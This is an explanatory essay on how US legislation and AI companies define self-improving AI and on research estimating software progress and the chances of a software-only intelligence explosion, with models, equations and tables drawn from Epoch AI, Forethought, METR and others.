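A law against self-improving AI must define self-improvement. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the act would ban AI that outperforms people in most areas or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The act would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had written rules for them.

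The bill goes further by banning any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece opposed to the bill, notes that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, including six the bill lists. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), is a system's ability to modify its own functions. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

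In November, Casar also called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred back to the broader bill. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a third measure, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

AI companies have also written definitions, as warning levels at which they promise stronger precautions. They revise these often, so the table gives the spring 2025 wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

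| Rule | What counts | Whether AI-led chip design would count |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Automating or greatly speeding up AI research; modifying one's own functions; any other trait that could lead to superintelligence | Arguably, under the first or last of these |
| Casar's narrower ban | AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, in Reason's description | Probably not, unless the final text mentions chips |
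| OpenAI's "Critical" level | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Only as far as the chips speed up the next model |
| Anthropic's higher level for AI research | Two years' worth of growth in effective training compute within one year | Yes, if the chips reach use in time |

An AI that designs a chip for other AI systems doesn't change itself, so the Act's clause on self-modification would not apply. That clause fits agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine much better, and read literally it might cover an agent that edits its own tools for searching files. The clause on AI research is a closer match for chip design. A prosecutor could argue that designing a chip such as Google's TPU, which exists to run AI, is AI research, but a chip company could reply that it is electrical engineering.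 The words "could lead to" are broad enough to include faster chips, but also a lot of ordinary computer science.

The bill might also cover AI systems already in use. When its sponsors announced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites a METR estimate published in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The bill's wording also covers automation that doesn't speed anything up, so it could apply even if a doubling isn't "great".

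Anthropic's threshold handles chips most consistently because it measures results, whatever their source. The company estimated that effective training compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, with a factor of 4.2 from more physical compute, 2.8 from better algorithms, and 3 from improvements made after the main training run. Reaching the threshold would take two years' growth in one, a factor of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. If software kept improving at its old rate, physical compute would have to grow more than a hundredfold in that year. Factories could hardly deliver that many new chips, so in practice AI would have to speed up software as well.

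## Whether software progress can be measured apart from hardware

Anthropic's estimate of growth in effective training compute multiplies separate factors for hardware and software. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly multiplies the gains from better chips, higher spending on chips and more efficient algorithms to get growth of about tenfold a year. Chips are fairly easy to count, but researchers have to infer the efficiency of software from how well AI models perform.

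### Compute saved at a fixed level of performance

The standard way to measure software progress is to fix a level of performance and track how much less compute developers need to reach it each year. If they needed 900 units of training compute one year and 300 the next, software became three times as efficient. Faster or cheaper chips don't affect the result directly, because compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, however long they take.

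Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection. A model's error on such a test, called its loss (L), falls roughly according to

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year's new methods act like a growing multiplier on N and D. Suppose a 2020 model predicts text as well as a 2016 model would with twice as many weights and twice as much text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so software has made each unit of compute worth four.

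On this basis, it took about 8.4 months for better software to halve the compute that a developer needed to match an earlier model, so software efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year. The halving time is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. Extended over 2014–2023, the trend implies that better software had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. But no pair of models in the data shows a software gain of even 10,000-fold.

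Developers also tended to adopt new methods and buy more compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. The analysis assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given time, but those with the best methods may also have had the most compute. Anson Ho, who co-led the study, discusses this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and calls one such criticism, by Parker Whitfill, potentially devastating, since it implies the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

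### Why the estimates differ so widely

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates software progress at roughly 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. Ho's best guess is now about 10, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50.

Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how much a model improves when its developer only adds compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then subtracted the improvement due to compute and attributed the rest to software. They estimated the effect of compute from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained by the same methods. The first two generations imply 5-fold and 4-fold software progress a year. Extra compute helped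 less in the third, so more of the improvement is attributed to software and the estimate rises to 20-fold. Their central estimate is 6-fold.

A simpler approach is to find models that reached about the same score and fit a line to their training compute over time. There are usually very few such models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, software would become more than 200 million times as efficient.

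Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the gain comes from better training data. This distinction matters to people who study algorithms, but better data still counts as software progress here because data is information. Distillation is harder to account for. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction in compute, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

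Most estimates cover mainly the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages, such as training a model to reason through problems, have contributed a great deal to recent progress, but companies publish little about how much compute they use for them. Ho's guess of 10 is meant to include these later stages.

Software progress can also be measured by the cost of *running* models. Tadepalli reports that, for models with public weights, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after allowing for a factor of about 1.3 from cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, suggests that most of this fall comes from distillation, in which small models learn from large ones that keep getting better. If so, the cheap models depend partly on the expensive chips used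 to train the large ones.

### Methods that save more at larger scale

Most of these estimates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training models with up to 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

An LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models today, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. In a comparison of the two, ten times as much compute reduced the avoidable part of the transformer's error by about 19% but the LSTM's by only 14%, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer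 to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

Gundlach and colleagues also replaced newer parts of the transformer with older ones. Most of the newer parts gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. At the modest level of performance, the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

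Another improvement that depends on scale is a better balance between model size and data. An influential 2020 rule was to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model, so a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, which in this example means about ten times each. The two rules work about equally well for fairly small training runs, but the older one wastes more and more compute as budgets grow.

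The table gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for a typical large training run of 2023, with about 10²² operations.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6 times | They assume not |
| All together | about 3,360 times | Mostly |

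The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to equal factors. The total gain might be about 20 times for a run of only 10¹⁶ operations. Tadepalli uses an earlier version of these figures and puts the part that doesn't depend on scale at just 9% a year.

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain, because the largest experiments were at least ten thousand times smaller than the training runs it describes. A 25% change in the gap between the two designs' rates of improvement can move the total as low as 485 or as high as nearly 36,000, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these variations. The study leaves out better data and everything since 2023.

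Their share may even be too low. The largest item in the third row is the mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into many parts and runs only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that it gives a constant gain of 2 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimated gains of 7 and 20 times for large training runs. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

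Scale-dependence makes it hard to say what a yearly rate of software progress means. In the forum post's example, developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing until 2025 except how much compute they use. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, the standard method will show tenfold software progress, although nobody has improved the software since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models trained on more compute each year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so they show no progress by that comparison.

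In the Epoch AI essay, Ho explains why these corrections could make a software-only explosion either more or less likely. Some earlier studies assumed that software became about 3 times as efficient each year. If the true figure is nearer 10, researchers have been getting more for their effort than those studies implied, which makes an explosion more likely. But if much of the gain came from applying a few old discoveries to larger and larger training runs, researchers' work explains less of it, and they might achieve much less with a fixed amount of compute.

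Ho now considers a software-only explosion less likely than before, but does not rule it out. Better data, or new methods found by AI researchers, might improve models a lot without larger training runs. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Forethought adds that today's larger budgets may have made possible improvements that researchers could not have found at smaller scales, so past progress at those scales may be a poor guide.

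### Dividing a joint gain

When a method's benefit depends on scale, there is no single correct way to divide progress between software and hardware. Suppose an old and a new method get these scores on some test:

| | 1 unit of compute | 100 units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 100 |
| New method | 2 | 1,000 |

A company that goes from the old method with 1 unit to the new method with 100 units raises its score from 1 to 1,000. If it changes the software first, the score rises to 2, so software accounts for a factor of 2 and hardware for the remaining factor of 500. If it buys the hardware first, the score rises to 100, so hardware accounts for a factor of 100 and software for the remaining factor of 10.

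One compromise is to take the geometric average over both orders. This credits software with a factor of √(2 × 10), or about 4.5, and hardware with a factor of √(500 × 100), or about 224. These multiply to the total gain of 1,000, and software's share is 22% on a logarithmic scale. But one could equally well average the points gained. Software adds 1 point if it comes first and 900 if it comes last, which averages to about 450 of the 999 points, or 45%.

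Anyone could check the four scores and the total, but the split between software and hardware depends on a convention about which to count first. If the new method had scored 200 on 100 units, it would have doubled the score at either scale, and software's factor would have been the same in either order.

Averages of this kind, called Shapley values, come from cooperative game theory. Ho and colleagues used them in 2024 to attribute 60–95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. Even with perfect data, another seemingly fair way of dividing the credit could have given different percentages.

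The convention for dividing credit doesn't affect how much a new method will help with a given amount of compute. If the company will have only 1 unit of compute next year, the new method will double its score. For a software-only explosion, that effect matters more than how credit for past progress is divided.

Computer scientists have sometimes tested old and new software on old and new machines. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider on programs that solve logic problems. Programs from 2019 on computers from about 1999 solved roughly as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Software and hardware improvements over those two decades had therefore helped about equally.

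With language models, people usually have to guess how much of the progress came from software and how much from hardware. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, later matched its performance on a set of tests for $73, about 600 times less. The forum post suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the code to the chips and 8 from better data. The total can't confirm this split, because many other sets of factors also multiply to 600.

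### Methods that suit particular chips

Hardware also affects which methods researchers develop. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay, arguing that an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are a leading example. Researchers had most of the basic techniques by the end of the 1980s, but large networks were impractical on ordinary processors, which do only a few calculations at once. They became popular around 2012, when researchers ran them on graphics chips, which were built mainly for video games and do thousands of calculations at once.

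Transformers suit such chips particularly well. To train an LSTM on a text of 1,000 tokens, a chip must process 1,000 steps in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer layer can process all 1,000 tokens together, mostly by multiplying large grids of numbers, which is what AI chips do best. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison leaves out this advantage because they counted operations, not time.

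FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, shows how much such a count can miss. When a transformer compares 1,000 tokens with each other, it produces a table of a million numbers. Standard code wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back, so the arithmetic circuits spent much of their time waiting for data. FlashAttention works on small blocks of the table that fit in a much faster memory on the chip, and recalculates some results rather than storing them. In one of Dao's tests, it did 13% more arithmetic but moved a ninth as much data, and finished nearly six times as fast.

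FlashAttention made the software slightly less efficient by the standard measure. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) nevertheless counts it among the improvements that save compute at any scale, while Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of progress. The gain also depends on the chip. The second version of FlashAttention reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed, so its developers designed a third version around that chip's features, which reached 75%.

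This kind of work is easy to count twice. In an example from the forum post, a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, but connecting them causes delays and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then make the software 1.5 times as efficient, which brings the figure back to 60%. An outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Multiplying the full increase in chips by 1.5 would overstate the total gain in computing power.

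DeepSeek's V3 model shows how closely a network's design can follow the hardware. V3 is a mixture of experts, and most of its layers contain 256 specialised parts, called experts, from which it chooses eight for each token. Those eight could be on chips in eight different machines. The links between DeepSeek's machines carried less than a third as much data per second as the links inside them, so the company added a rule to the software that limited each token to four machines. With faster links, the rule might have no benefit and only restrict which experts the model could choose.

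Josephson notes that the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on chips with faster connections. DeepSeek's methods account for much of this elevenfold difference. But Josephson adds that the most important of these methods work best at large scale, so the comparison doesn't show how many chip-hours they would save in a small training run.

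Models also influence chips. In a 2025 paper on V3, DeepSeek's engineers listed what they wanted from future hardware, including a single network to replace the separate links inside and between machines. That August, the company said its V3.1 model used a low-precision number format designed for upcoming Chinese chips. If a model and a chip are designed to work together, testing the model on older chips and the chip with older models may understate the improvement in both.

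### Tests on identical chips

Researchers can still measure the effect of a particular software change cleanly if they run the old and new methods on identical chips, tune both with equal care, and report the size of the training runs.

In an online contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The starting code took 45 minutes in 2024, and by mid-2025 the record was under three minutes. The hardware stayed the same, so the fifteenfold speedup came from software. That figure applies only to a small model on those chips, and some of the tricks would not work as well on other models or hardware.

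Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated progress in training recipes from progress in data in a similar way. They took seven published recipes for building and training a model, and seven collections of training text, from 2019 to 2025. They trained a small model with every combination, using the same amount of compute each time, and scored each model on ten fairly easy tests. Adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the benefit of better data depended little on the recipe.

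In larger training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, the measured gain in training efficiency since 2019 was 12-fold from better data and 3.7-fold from better recipes. Multiplying these gives 44, but the newest data and recipe together made training only about 15 times as efficient. So the efficiency gains from two improvements may not multiply, even when the improvements barely interact in their effect on test scores.

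Patel and Han warn that their experiment probably underestimates how much the recipes help, because many of them were designed to keep very large training runs from failing. Careful data filtering may also matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Repeating the experiment at larger scales would help settle this, but a full grid at the largest scale would take 49 of the most expensive training runs in the world. For the most capable models, researchers will probably have to keep extrapolating from smaller ones.

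## Whether AI progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

AI companies were hiring more researchers and buying more chips throughout the period these measurements cover. Whether AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much those researchers can achieve without more chips for experiments.

### A model with AI researchers and no new chips

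Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the basic model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The model starts with one AI that can do every part of AI research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies.

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress continues but slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting shorter as long as each takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. If each took twice as many papers as the last, every doubling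 would take the same time, because the number of AIs also doubles.

Eth and Davidson express this condition with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software has "doubled" when the same chips supply twice as much AI research, whether from more copies or from better ones. The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

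1. If one doubling of total research doubles software r times, then doubling software once requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AIs do research twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

This factor is below 1, and progress accelerates, whenever r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

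| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

Taken literally, the formula gives infinite progress after about nine months when r is 1.2. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits and to reach zero at those limits. But they see no reason for the limits to be only slightly above human ability.

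Software could also improve a great deal even if progress slows over time. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, and progress would then slow further.

The formula assumes that AI researchers never duplicate each other's work and that their labour is all that research needs. Davidson and Tom Houlden drop both assumptions in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their version, each doubling takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p is how many times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of AI labour suddenly doubles. Their central guess for p is 0.3. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but much more gently. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 in the simpler formula.

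### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past software progress, before AI automates research. If software efficiency doubled three times in some field while total research doubled twice, r was 1.5. Studies usually measure the amount of research by the number of people in the field. The table includes estimates that Eth and Davidson collected, mostly from the research group Epoch AI, and a later estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Tadepalli quotes.

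| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning video games from limited practice | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The range for computer vision, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4. The number of people in a field is also a crude measure of research, since it doesn't reflect their skill or how many chips they have.

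Because the figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better scaffolds and new abilities, Eth and Davidson raise them to a rough range of 1 to 4. They then lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed. Davidson had earlier estimated r for AI chips at about 5, so chip research seems to have had even higher returns than software research, though its results take longer to put into use.

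Davidson and Houlden make their adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Effect | r |
|---|---|---|
| Start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | A judgement | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer invent methods for ever larger machines | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
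| Ideas become harder to find before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months.

The final value of r is very sensitive to these choices. Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 2 for capability, a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of how much more productive people of higher ability are. Repeating their calculation with 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. Their own range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and they estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

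They also guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. That range includes the trillionfold estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

In their simulations, replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, initially makes software progress about 8 times as fast, and r determines what happens after that. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. Progress could reach the three-year threshold even if it sped up early and then slowed down.

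### The compute objection

Researchers test new training methods by training models, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. They could choose and design experiments more carefully, but critics argue that once every experiment was as informative as possible, progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (the Greek letter sigma). A common formula for research output, giving equal weight to compute (K) and labour (L), is

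output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. With compute fixed at 1, output is 1 / (½ + ½ ÷ L). In the table, output is 1 when both inputs are 1. As labour (L) grows, ½ ÷ L shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited AI labour could never more than double research output.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
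|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

The value of σ has little effect for small increases in labour and a very large one for big increases. A ceiling of 16 on research output would still allow very fast progress for a time. But the acceleration would eventually end, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research output can't rise past the ceiling.

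*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) discusses a version of this objection from Epoch AI. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make that research only about five times as fast.

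### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. In their model, software quality A improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where θ is a constant, φ (phi) describes how existing software affects the rate of improvement, and F is research effort from compute and labour. λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

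If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and an explosion requires φ + λ to be above 1, which is equivalent to r being above 1 when φ is below 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to be above 1. A φ that high would mean that even a fixed team of people could make software improve faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in their model the possibility of a software-only explosion depends largely on σ.

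They estimated σ from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If the relative price of compute halves and companies then use six times as much compute per employee, σ is about 2.6, because 2^2.6 is about 6. Their data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024.

| | Model based on compute | Model based on large experiments |
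|---|---|---|
| What researchers need besides labour | Any research compute | Experiments close in size to the largest training runs |
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Meaning | Labour replaces compute easily | Labour can't replace experiments |

The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two models lead to opposite conclusions because compute became much cheaper while training runs became much larger. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment the size of that run costs ten times as much as before. Companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell, so compute looks like a good replacement for labour. But if they needed experiments that large, they were paying more and more for something essential.

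The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second model's equation, so the close fit to the data is weak evidence that the model is right. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they had to estimate many salaries.

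Chan and colleagues take these results to mean that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether experiments must grow that way.

### Davidson's replies and their weaknesses

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing are a good guide to AI research. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply AI labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Other forecasters surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best.

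Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson argues that AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They might learn to choose better experiments that quickly, but they could need scarce chips to test a new way of working.

A stronger reply is that research needs compute only to run experiments. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. The number of experiments would then grow along with the amount of AI labour.

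Critics can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. If a company's largest run uses all its chips for a month, it can do only twelve such runs a year. More efficient software would improve the model each run produces, but would not increase the number of runs.

Davidson objects that if large experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. Training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of large experiments that researchers could run fell. But the number of researchers also rose, which could have made up for having fewer experiments. Some of the measured progress also came from applying older methods at larger scales, which developers could not keep doing on a fixed stock of chips.

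Researchers might also learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which of several new methods will work best at that scale. Better scaffolds and prompts need less compute to test, but the underlying model may limit how much they can improve performance.

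Davidson's last main argument is that the ceilings are implausibly low. An unlimited number of brilliant researchers could find every bug, stop failing experiments early and improve every part of the code. Davidson finds it hard to believe that all this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and thinks even a 30-fold ceiling is rather low. That suggests a σ of about 0.83 or more. But this is an intuition about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson accepts that a critic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

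Davidson expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of compute would have little effect on the early stages of an explosion but might stop the later ones. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a very large software-only explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year.

The time needed for training could also slow an explosion. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still train the new model with ten times as much effective compute. Training time would then delay an explosion without necessarily preventing it, as long as each generation improved training enough to shorten the next run.

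### When AI can do only part of the research

Eth and Davidson assume that AI already does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks at first, and people do the rest. Progress has two parts. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks.

If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't take over more tasks, people become the bottleneck. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. If AI could do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour on them would raise research output to only about 6 times what people could produce alone. If it could do 90%, the maximum would be about 370 times. For progress to keep accelerating, AI therefore has to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

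If only capability improves, the AI workforce stops growing. AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to supply labour for all of it. A software-only explosion therefore needs both of these conditions to hold:

- Efficiency: λ × η > β
- Capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Here, when AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) percent. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ again allows for duplicated work.

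Both conditions are easier to use when restated as returns that must exceed 1, much like r. Efficiency returns are λη/β, which Tadepalli estimates by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff grew about 2.4-fold. On the model's logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the estimated efficiency returns are 1.07.

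Tadepalli measures capability using METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023, the length of task that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the trend to software and the rest to more compute, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

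| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this does not mean a real explosion is 49% likely, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on the model being right.

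The simulations are more useful for finding the weaker condition, which was efficiency in 80% of them. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, whereas knowing σ would remove only about 2%. Even if σ were zero, the central estimates would give capability returns of about 1.35.

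The compute objection still matters. Tadepalli's σ describes how well one research task can replace another, whereas Whitfill and Wu's describes how well labour can replace research compute. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so an explosion that occurs in the model might stall in reality if the AIs had too few chips to test their ideas.

The model also leaves out some reasons to expect faster progress. In the model, the share of tasks only people can do shrinks but never reaches zero, so it doesn't cover full automation. If an AI were far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task.

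### What researchers could do with fewer chips

A direct test of the compute objection would compare the progress of similar research teams with different numbers of chips. The AI 2027 forecasters instead asked AI researchers what would happen if they had a tenth as much compute. According to Davidson and Houlden, the researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly.

This loss is much smaller than the formula with equal weights implies. With a tenth of the compute and the same labour, the formula gives a slowdown of 82% if σ is 0.5 and 68% if it is 1. Either the researchers were too optimistic or compute matters less than equal weights imply. But we can learn little about the ceiling from these answers, because a tenfold cut is far milder than the shortage that millions of AI researchers would face.

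Better data from AI companies would help. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring the companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose compute was still growing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with access to internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

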